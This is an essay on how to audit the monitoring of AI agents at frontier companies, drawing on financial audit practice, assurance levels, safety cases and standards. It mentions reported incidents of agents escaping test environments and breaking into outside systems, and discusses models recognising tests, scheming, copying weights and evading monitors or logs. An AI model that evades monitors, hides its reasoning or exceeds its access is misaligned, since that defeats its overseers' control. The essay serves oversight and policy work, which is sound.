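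A financial auditor who distrusts a company's controls can often test the accounts directly. The US Department of Defense has 149 financial management systems, some running on 50-year-old code. For its 2026 audit, officials drew statistical samples from a newer data platform to avoid relying on the old systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The department as a whole still failed, but 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed.

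Direct testing is practical because the samples can be small. The pump company's auditor will accept an error of up to 5% of the balance and expects to find none. By the rule of three, the sample needed for 95% confidence is

3 ÷ 0.05 = 60

If all 60 invoices are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the balance is overstated by less than $2 million. A sample of 60 would also be enough if customers owed $40 billion, as long as the auditor accepted an error of 5%.

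Now suppose that an AI company will tolerate one catastrophic action, such as an agent copying the model's weights to an outside server, in every million runs. The same formula gives

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000

At five minutes per transcript, reading three million would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. And one in a million is a generous limit. A company with 100,000 runs a day has 36.5 million a year, so it could have 36 such actions and still meet the limit. If it could not accept even one a year, the formula would ask for about 110 million transcripts, three times as many as exist. (The formula assumes a very large population. In practice, the auditor would have to read 95% of the year's transcripts to have a 95% chance of including a single bad one.)

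Financial auditors can also sort invoices by amount and check the largest, but transcripts aren't labelled with how much harm they involve. The nearest equivalent is the monitor's own score, which doesn't help auditors find what the monitor missed. Concentrating on runs with access to model weights would help, but there may be far too many of those to check as well.

The pump company's auditor can audit the controls in addition to the accounts. An auditor of model monitoring has no practical way to check for harm without relying on the controls, and so must mostly judge how well they find it.

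### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

Errors in accounts are all measured in money, so an auditor can add a $300,000 pricing error to a $500,000 invoice that the company counted twice, and compare the total with the $2 million limit. A misused password and a sabotaged experiment can't be added because they have no common unit. An auditor could put a price on routine damage, such as the cost of restoring a server, but not on a kind of harm that has never happened. This is a difference in kind, but it matters less in practice than it seems to, because auditors of internal control already grade weaknesses by severity without adding them up. An AI company could set a separate limit for each class of harm, such as one miss in ten for changes to another team's files and one in a hundred for attempts to copy weights, but it would have no single figure for all of them together.

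Auditors of model monitoring also find it much harder to get outside confirmation. The pump company's bank and customers keep their own records and usually have no reason to lie for it. No outsider keeps comparable records of what AI agents do inside a company's network. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing the company used, and an organisation whose server an agent broke into might report it, but neither would know what the agent did on the company's own machines. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem. If no outsider can confirm how many pumps are in the warehouse, the auditor watches the count. An auditor of model monitoring could similarly watch known test traffic arrive in the log, rather than accept a file that the company has prepared.

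A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and financial auditors have met the same problem in fraud. A warehouse manager who knows which branch the auditors will visit can move stock there the night before, so auditors make unannounced visits and vary their samples. They also look at the pressures that might lead a manager to falsify the figures, but nobody understands a model's motives nearly as well. However, an auditor can test the same saved model on a thousand variations of one situation, which is impossible with a person.

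Auditors are also used to testing automated controls. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a trade body for US auditors, explains that if a control relies on data from a computer system, the auditor should test both the control and the safeguards that keep the data accurate and complete. For a monitor, that means testing the logs it reads. But most automated controls follow fixed rules. Software that blocks any payment above $10,000 without a second approval treats every such payment the same way, so the auditor can test it once and then check that nobody has changed it.

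A monitor that is itself an AI model may catch a theft in one transcript and miss a very similar theft in another. Human approvers are inconsistent too, and auditors have always had to sample their decisions, so the difference is again one of degree. Shared blind spots are a more serious concern. Accountants separate duties so that the clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, that separation may be only nominal.

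Financial auditors also know that their conclusions go stale, and one of their rules puts a number on it. When a company sells securities, its auditor may write to the banks handling the sale that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that certain figures have changed since the last accounts. The auditor may do this only within 135 days of the end of the last period it audited or reviewed, according to The Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026). (In November 2026, the PCAOB proposed tying the limit to the company's next filing deadline instead.)

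A company might replace its monitor several times in 135 days. Such frequent change makes an audit more expensive but doesn't alter its nature. To deal with it, Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would have auditors review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and again after a release or a serious incident. Automated checks would cover daily changes in settings.

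The people who bear the losses are different too. An error in accounts is material if it would change an investor's decision, and an investor who dislikes the audit report can sell. A hospital whose records an AI agent corrupts may never have dealt with the company that built the agent, and it makes no decision based on that company's audit. A materiality threshold based on the decisions of the audit's readers therefore doesn't protect the hospital. The company, which also pays the auditor, has reason to prefer a looser threshold than the hospital would.

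Financial regulation has faced this problem with banks, whose failures can cost taxpayers a great deal. Public authorities set the minimum capital a bank must hold, and the auditor doesn't decide how much risk the public should bear. Nobody has yet set such a limit for monitoring. Auditing it therefore differs in kind from an ordinary audit of accounts, and better audit technique won't remove that difference.

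### Levels of assurance

The pump company's auditor gives reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. It collects enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that the accounts are fair. Limited assurance takes less work. An auditor mainly questions managers and looks for figures that seem odd compared with last year's, then says only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

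The wording of the auditor's conclusion would make a big difference in monitoring. An auditor could write "Nothing came to our attention" after two weeks of interviews, but to write "In our opinion, the monitoring operated effectively from January to June", the auditor would need tests spread over those six months. The Accord would allow either conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how long the audit lasts, how much the auditor can see, and whether the auditor could detect a company trying to deceive it.

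| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus a little non-public information | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company didn't disclose; any deliberate concealment |
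| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; policies that staff don't follow; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas it didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, for example through tampered monitoring |
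| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on direct evidence, and might repeat some of the company's tests to see whether the results match. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to convince even a party that expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government.

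The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. It very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the paper projected that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

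AAL-1 seems too low for an audit of monitoring. At that level, the auditor studies one system and learns little about how the company treats its internal deployments, where an agent may have the most dangerous permissions. The paper notes that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit. AAL-2 includes the logs, incident records and interviews that an auditor would need to compare a monitoring policy with what staff do.

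Even an AAL-2 audit provides less assurance than a financial audit against deception. Financial auditors must plan for the possibility of fraud, although they often fail to find it, whereas auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption may be reasonable while companies volunteer for audits, but it will be harder to defend once a company has a lot to lose from a bad result.

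### The record of financial auditing

Financial auditors sometimes sign an opinion without enough evidence to support it, despite detailed rules and long experience. The PCAOB, which inspects their work, calls this a Part I.A finding, its most serious class. In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and made such findings in 23% of them, down from 38% a year earlier (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) did much better than most of the other firms.

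| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

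These percentages don't describe all audits, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, as the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out on the profession's behalf. The auditor may have had too little evidence and still reached the right answer. But readers need the auditor to have enough evidence, because otherwise they have only the company's word.

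The latest improvement is also questionable. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that a more lenient regulator is a more likely explanation for the Big Four's results than a sudden improvement at all four firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't see whether the board removed any.

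The analysis describes this as speculation. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, which is consistent with a softer regulator but proves nothing about inspections. Inspectors were still finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a worldwide survey of audit regulators found a slight rise in the share of inspected audits with problems. The fall in US rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of it reflects better auditing.

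In June 2020, shortly before it collapsed, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for years. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked directly with a Singapore bank that was supposed to hold much of the money, and had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, but asking a bank to confirm a balance is one of the oldest and simplest audit procedures. An auditor of model monitoring who accepted a screenshot of a dashboard as proof of coverage would be making the same mistake, and people would be less likely to go looking for missing transcripts than for missing cash.

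Inspection can uncover a poor audit before the client collapses. PCAOB inspectors review individual audits and the firm as a whole, including its training and how it pays its partners. Auditors work knowing that their audits may be inspected, according to The National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. The published results also help clients. In 2025, the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the board members who oversee the auditor. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the chairs found trends in deficiencies and comparisons with other firms useful in judging their own auditor.

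The Accord does not provide for anyone to inspect the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because the Accord has only six signatories, the nonprofit could re-examine every audit instead of only the riskiest. It could also run its own planted cases to check whether it got the same detection rate as the auditor. It would need a secure budget and a board that the audited companies' political allies could not easily replace.

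## Which standards could an auditor assess against?

An auditor might find that a company's monitor flags 85% of planted test cases and that a person looks at each flag within two hours. The auditor needs criteria to judge whether that is good enough, and monitoring has no equivalent of the accounting rules. The four candidates are the company's own claims, standards for how a company manages AI, criteria for security controls combined with technical tests, and a performance standard that sets minimum figures for the monitoring itself.

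### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants who examine something other than past accounts, such as a factory's emissions, often work under an international assurance standard called ISAE 3000. Before accepting the job, they have to check that the criteria they will assess against have five qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | A criterion for monitoring that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | "The company keeps its logs in a single format" |
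| Completeness | Nothing that could affect those decisions is missing | A minimum coverage with no minimum detection rate |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach much the same result | "The monitoring is robust" |
| Neutrality | The criterion doesn't favour a good or a bad result | A detection rate on attacks the company picked because its monitor catches them |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what the result means | "Scores at least 7 on the company's internal risk index" |

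An auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised body that consulted openly, unless something suggests otherwise. The auditor can't presume this about criteria that a company wrote for itself. Readers also need access to the criteria to know what the company passed.

The Accord's phrase "operating as intended" is not a reliable standard for an audit. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

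### The company's own claims

Companies already publish claims that an auditor could test. Some appear in safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable, and others in risk reports, which describe how dangerous the company thinks its models are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, claims that the company monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". An auditor could check this against a separate count of agent runs from the servers. The auditor and the company would first have to agree on what counts as a tool, and on whether a quick check by a weak model counts as monitoring.

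Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method in which outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publicly report the results. The method focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point.

Apollo's work at OpenAI will follow this pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that Apollo is to assess:

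1. Nothing in training rewarded models for subverting their developer.
2. Even demanding tests and red-teaming fail to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's staff were using it for their work.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

These claims are relevant and easy to understand. They also support one another, because finding no subversion in internal use means little unless the monitoring could have detected it. If the monitoring had a 40% chance of catching each attempt, it would miss all three of three independent attempts about 22% of the time.

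The word "detectable" makes the claim unreliable as a criterion, though, because two competent assessors could look at the same logs and disagree about whether the claim holds. The word could mean that a monitor would catch nine attempts in ten, or that a patient researcher could find one afterwards. A better version would be that the monitor flags, within ten minutes, at least 90% of planted runs in which a model reasons about evading oversight, using attacks that the assessor chose. The four claims are also incomplete as criteria for monitoring as a whole, because they leave out what the company does after a detection.

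The obvious objection to auditing companies against their own claims is that a company can pass by claiming little. A company that claims to review 99% of its internal agent runs but actually reviews 97% would fail, while one that promises "appropriate monitoring of higher-risk internal use" and reviews 40% would pass. The audit would reward the company with worse monitoring and give the other a reason to make vaguer claims next year.

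Defenders of the method can reply that the company doesn't have to choose the claims. If assessors put the same list to every developer, readers can see when a company refuses to make a claim about internal use. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves, instead of only validating the approach a company has selected. They also want auditors to compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice.

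This reply mostly succeeds, but outsiders who decide what a company must claim, and how precisely, are writing a standard and need some authority to do so. Until outsiders set such requirements, auditing against a company's claims works best for exposing false statements. That is still worth doing, especially when customers and officials rely on those statements.

### Safety cases

It is harder for a company to pass an audit by leaving something out if it has to present a safety case rather than a list of separate claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts from a main claim, such as "this training run won't let an agent harm anyone outside its test environment". The company divides that into smaller claims, for instance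 that the agent can't reach the internet, that the monitor would notice if it did, and that someone would stop it in time. Each of these needs evidence, so if the company has none for the last one, the auditor can see that the argument is incomplete.

The day before the Accord, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

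The proposal includes guidelines for what such documents should cover. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers:

- hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it
- track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress
- store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage
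- run a live monitor with high recall, which is another name for the detection rate
- have an alert system that contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the run

An auditor could check several items in these guidelines with little room for dispute, such as whether graders see the reasoning. "High recall" is the most important item for an audit of monitoring, but it is also the vaguest because the guidelines don't give a number. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside and outside the company.

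OpenAI has published some evidence of the kind a safety case would use. It replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is good evidence that the new system would catch the same attack again, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different attack, because OpenAI's engineers knew about this one when they expanded the system.

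A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, even though an independent adviser had taken part. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record of service. An AI company with no known incidents could easily make the same assumption. An auditor should therefore look for flaws in the argument, not just check that each claim has a supporting document.

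Someone also has to decide what "acceptably safe" means in a safety case. If the company decides, its criteria are no more neutral than any other claim it makes about itself.

### Management-system standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, avoids that problem because a committee of outsiders wrote it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The company has to write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave out any of them if it justifies doing so. The company then has to measure how well the management system performs, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

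For monitoring, the company must keep event logs at least while an AI system is in use, and must decide at which other stages of the system's life to keep them. It must also decide what to measure, how and when. The company itself decides what counts as good performance.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, including rules on what auditors must know about AI and how to work out the time an audit needs. This should make the certificates more consistent, but auditors would still be checking against ISO/IEC 42001.

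Neither standard contains a minimum detection rate. A company whose monitor catches 5% of planted attacks could keep its certificate if it had measured the rate, reported it to management and begun work on improving it. The certifier would have grounds to object if the company had set a target of 90% and then ignored the result, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't stop the company from choosing an easy target.

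Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The certifier need not have made a mistake, because the certificate did not cover how many incidents Anthropic would notice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk only as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, which is much weaker than claiming to meet them.

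Management standards do well on reliability and neutrality but badly on completeness. They are still useful because many monitoring failures start with poor management. If nobody is responsible for connecting new tools to the monitor, coverage will fall however good the monitor is. A rule that every tool must have a named owner is also unlikely to go out of date when the next model appears.

### Control criteria and technical tests

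SOC 2, the examination that cloud providers commission for their customers, deals more directly with daily operations. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, maintains its criteria. One criterion requires a company to monitor its systems for anomalies that point to malicious acts, disasters or errors, and to determine whether they are security events. The profession wrote this with intruders and faulty servers in mind. An agent that uses a valid password for the wrong purpose may not produce such an anomaly, so a company could meet the criterion with ordinary security software and no monitor that reads transcripts.

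The AICPA is updating the criteria. Its working group will take comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The Accord's signatories should have their own minimum standards about two weeks later, so they can't wait for the final text.

A newer standard, AIUC-1, is specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025, and it covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent and issues the certificate, while a separate audit firm collects evidence and writes the detailed report, according to Schellman (2026), the first such audit firm. The tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, and AIUC repeats its testing every quarter.

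Sensiba, an accounting firm that AIUC accredited in November, says that auditors review a company's production code, configuration and logs (Sensiba, 2026). Its first certification assessment was of Cresta, whose customer service AI is very different from an unreleased frontier model working on its developer's own code. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate has considerable freedom to decide what to submit.

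On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The combination makes sense because an accountant can check whether a control ran for six months but may not know how to attack an agent. AIUC's testers can do that, but they learn little from it about who was reading the alerts during those months.

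Even together, these standards may leave the monitor untested. Suppose an agent resists 4,950 of 5,000 adversarial prompts. This shows how well the agent resists attacks, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the company's monitor flagged the 50 that succeeded. The testers could fix this by giving those 50 transcripts to the auditor, who would then check how many reached a human reviewer and how quickly.

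Quarterly retests are a big improvement on an annual certificate, but if a company replaces its monitor the day after a test, the new one may go untested for three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also warned, in an undated text, that the science is too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. An AIUC-1 certificate is defensible if readers understand it as proof that an agent met a particular standard, not that the agent is safe.

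### A performance standard for monitoring

The most direct criteria would be minimum figures for coverage, detection rate and response time. As of December 2026, no published standard or public draft appears to set such figures for frontier models.

The organisations likely to write a monitoring standard have worked on related subjects. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. The framework recommends monitoring AI systems in use but does not specify how much a monitor should catch. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which emphasises security and enabling agents from different makers to work together. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023,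 publishes reports on how its members test models and manage risk.

Much of the drafting in 2026 has dealt with how evaluators should work. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on companies to use several independent evaluators and let them disclose their methods, findings and access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended ways to design valid evaluations and offered them as input to emerging standards.

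Even those questions remain open. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled. An assessor could satisfy every principle in these documents and still be unable to decide whether 85% is a pass.

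Nobody has published a pass mark, for good reasons. A detection rate depends on the attacks that the tester plants, so a monitor that catches 90% in one company's test may be worse than one that catches 70% in another's. A shared set of attacks would make the figures comparable, but companies could then adjust their monitors to that set. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that safety evaluations can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that minor design choices can change the results. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from single models to systems of several agents adds many more sources of variation.

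Results also vary by chance, so a standard has to specify how many cases to plant. If the pass mark is 80% and a monitor's true detection rate is 75%, the monitor has a 23% chance of passing with 60 planted cases, but a chance well below 1% with 600. A company that failed a short test could retake it, so the standard should also specify which attempts count.

Other fields set pass marks for imperfect tests. US rules require clinical laboratories to get at least 80% of their test samples right for most types of analysis, but 100% for blood group typing, where a single mistake can kill a patient. A standard for monitoring could likewise set a modest minimum for catching agents that edit another team's files and a much stricter one for catching agents that try to copy a model's weights.

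A sensible first version of a standard could leave out pass marks and specify only how to count agent runs, who chooses the planted attacks, how many to plant and when to start timing responses. If every company reported results this way for a year, whoever set the pass marks would at least know what existing systems can do.

### One control, four verdicts

To see how much the choice of criteria matters, take a company that says "all internal agent activity is reviewed". An auditor examines the six months from January to June and finds that:

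- Internal agents completed one million runs, and 970,000 of them reached the monitor.
- The other 30,000 came from a research tool that nobody had connected. The company's internal auditors noticed this in April and gave an engineer until August to fix it.
- Of 200 harmful runs that the auditor staged in the connected tools, the monitor flagged 120.
- A person typically read a flagged transcript four hours after the flag.

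In this example, the performance standard requires at least 99% coverage, at least 80% detection, and human review within an hour. These figures are invented.

| Criteria | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's claim | Fail | The monitor reviewed 97% of runs, not all of them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Pass | The company found the gap itself, made someone responsible and set a date |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Depends on the scope | The missing tool counts as a failure of the control only if the examination includes that tool; the technical tests concern the agent's behaviour |
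| Performance standard | Fail | Coverage is 97%, detection 60% and review time four hours |

The claim is ambiguous. If "reviewed" means a person read the transcript, the company has missed its target by far more than 3%. The company could have passed without changing its monitoring if it had written "all activity in our main coding tool".

Suppose the engineer then connects the research tool. In the next audit, the claim is true, the internal auditors have closed their finding, and the SOC 2 accountant has no missing tool to report. The company could pass all three checks while its monitor still misses 40% of staged harm. It would fail only against a performance standard, which nobody has written.

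### Who should write the standard?

The Accord leaves the work to the companies, which have some advantages. They know about incidents no outsider has seen, can test a proposed rule on their own logs before adopting it, and can change it within days if it turns out to be wrong. Boise State Public Radio quotes OpenAI as saying it expects to share what it learns to help establish best practices across the industry.

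However, the companies would be writing the standard they are assessed against. If the six companies' monitors catch between 55% and 90% of planted attacks, and each company can block the standard, the minimum catch rate is unlikely to be much above 55%. A higher minimum would require at least one company to vote for a standard it fails. The companies might still agree on how to measure performance, since agreeing on a method doesn't commit any company to failing.

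Evaluators and professional bodies can more easily be neutral. An evaluator that works with several companies can see which monitoring practices work and knows how to design attacks that a company hasn't prepared for. Accountants know much less about models but have long experience of writing criteria that different auditors apply in the same way. The AICPA also invites public comment before changing its criteria. Desai argues that AI assurance needs both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

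However, many of these bodies also earn money from assessments or depend on the companies for access, so they have reasons not to write a standard their clients would reject. They also can't require anyone to use it. If there were several private standards, a company could choose the one it was most likely to pass.

A government could require all developers to meet one standard. It could also decide how many missed attacks are tolerable, acting on behalf of outsiders such as a hospital whose records an agent corrupts. This is the strongest argument for public involvement. But public bodies often work slowly and may lack people who understand the latest models, and a new administration can weaken a standard for political reasons.

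The PCAOB-style nonprofit that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a compromise, because the government would approve its standards. It could begin as the PCAOB did. American accountants wrote their own auditing standards until 2002, when Congress gave the job to the new board for audits of listed companies. In 2003, the board adopted the profession's existing standards on an interim basis, then replaced them over many years.

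A standard could soon be out of date, whoever writes it. A standard written in early 2026 might sensibly have required a monitor to read each agent's written reasoning, since access to the reasoning greatly improves detection. But if later models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a company could meet the requirement while its monitor got less and less information. The standard might even do harm by directing money to a method that no longer worked. Brundage and colleagues list outdated standards among the main dangers for AI auditing, along with the risk that auditing becomes a checkbox exercise.

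Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature standards, even voluntary ones, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he thinks that research alone could take decades to produce mature risk management. He therefore recommends releasing early versions, marking them as preliminary and revising them often, much as AI companies develop their products. Critics, he suggests, should pay less attention to an early version's lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the open questions. (Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.)

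This is a persuasive argument for starting early, but an auditor needs a standard that doesn't change during the audit. A company that misses a 90% target in March shouldn't be able to publish an 80% target in April and pass in June. Each version should be dated and fixed for a given audit period, with changes applying only to the next one.

The parts of the standard also go out of date at different rates, which suggests dividing the work of writing them. Evaluators and accountants could write the rules for measuring and reporting now, using the companies' data. They could keep the planted attacks in a separate, confidential set and replace them every few months. A public authority could set the pass marks once it had a year or so of comparable results. Each version should have an expiry date, after which auditors may no longer use it, so that an old rule stays in use only if someone decides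 to renew it.

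## Who has the skills to audit monitoring?

Auditing monitoring takes six skills, whichever standard a company accepts, and few people have more than two or three of them.

| Skill | What the auditor does with it | What an auditor without it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model behaviour | Works out from a transcript what an agent did and whether it knew it was out of bounds | An agent that uses a stray password and describes the step as routine |
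| Testing monitors | Designs harmful runs that the company hasn't prepared for | A monitor that catches only familiar attacks |
| Security engineering | Looks for ways an agent could get around the logs or disable the monitor | A program that runs outside the agent's logged tools |
| Statistics | Decides how many cases to plant and how far the result applies | A good score based on too few cases |
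| Examining controls and evidence | Checks that a control ran all year and that the records are complete | Nine days in April when no transcripts reached the monitor |
| Interviewing | Learns from staff how they actually work | A team that routinely bypasses the monitor to save time |

Some weaknesses only show up when a team combines these skills. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. A conventional security tester might have stopped there, but CAISI then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

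Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But interviewing employees is hard because they may be afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, 2026). One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An interviewer in that setting has to distinguish employees who have seen nothing wrong from those who are afraid to report a problem.

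### The candidates

The non-profit evaluators know the models best. METR reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the company's monitors. Apollo Research specialises in studying models that scheme against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro. These groups have much less experience checking that a control ran every week for a year, or keeping records that would let another auditor repeat the work.

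Commercial evaluators tend to be narrower. Vals AI builds benchmarks for professional tasks. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), argues that the industry has invested trillions in producing intelligence and comparatively little in measuring it. He has a commercial interest in that argument, and measuring how well a model does professional work is different from measuring how well a monitor catches sabotage. Irregular's work is more relevant, because it stages cyberattacks by AI models in simulated company networks. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, which could become valuable to auditors if models' written reasoning gets less informative. For now, Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

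Accounting firms and accredited assessment firms such as Schellman know how to examine controls, question managers and sign an opinion. Most have never staged a run in which an agent sabotages research, and would struggle to judge whether someone else's was realistic. Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty is to work inside Anthropic, doesn't fit neatly into any group, because it is a consulting firm that has AI specialists but doesn't audit companies' accounts.

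AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US know about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have access to government expertise that private evaluators lack. The UK government put an initial £100 million into AISI's predecessor in 2023. But both institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, and a change of government policy could redirect their work. Hashim argued in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. A government institute would need both the authority and the staff to take over that decision.

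The table gives a rough judgement of each group. Individual organisations vary a lot.

| Skill | Non-profit evaluators | Commercial evaluators | Accounting and assessment firms | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model behaviour | Strong | Varies | Little | Strong |
| Testing monitors | Strong | Some | Little | Some |
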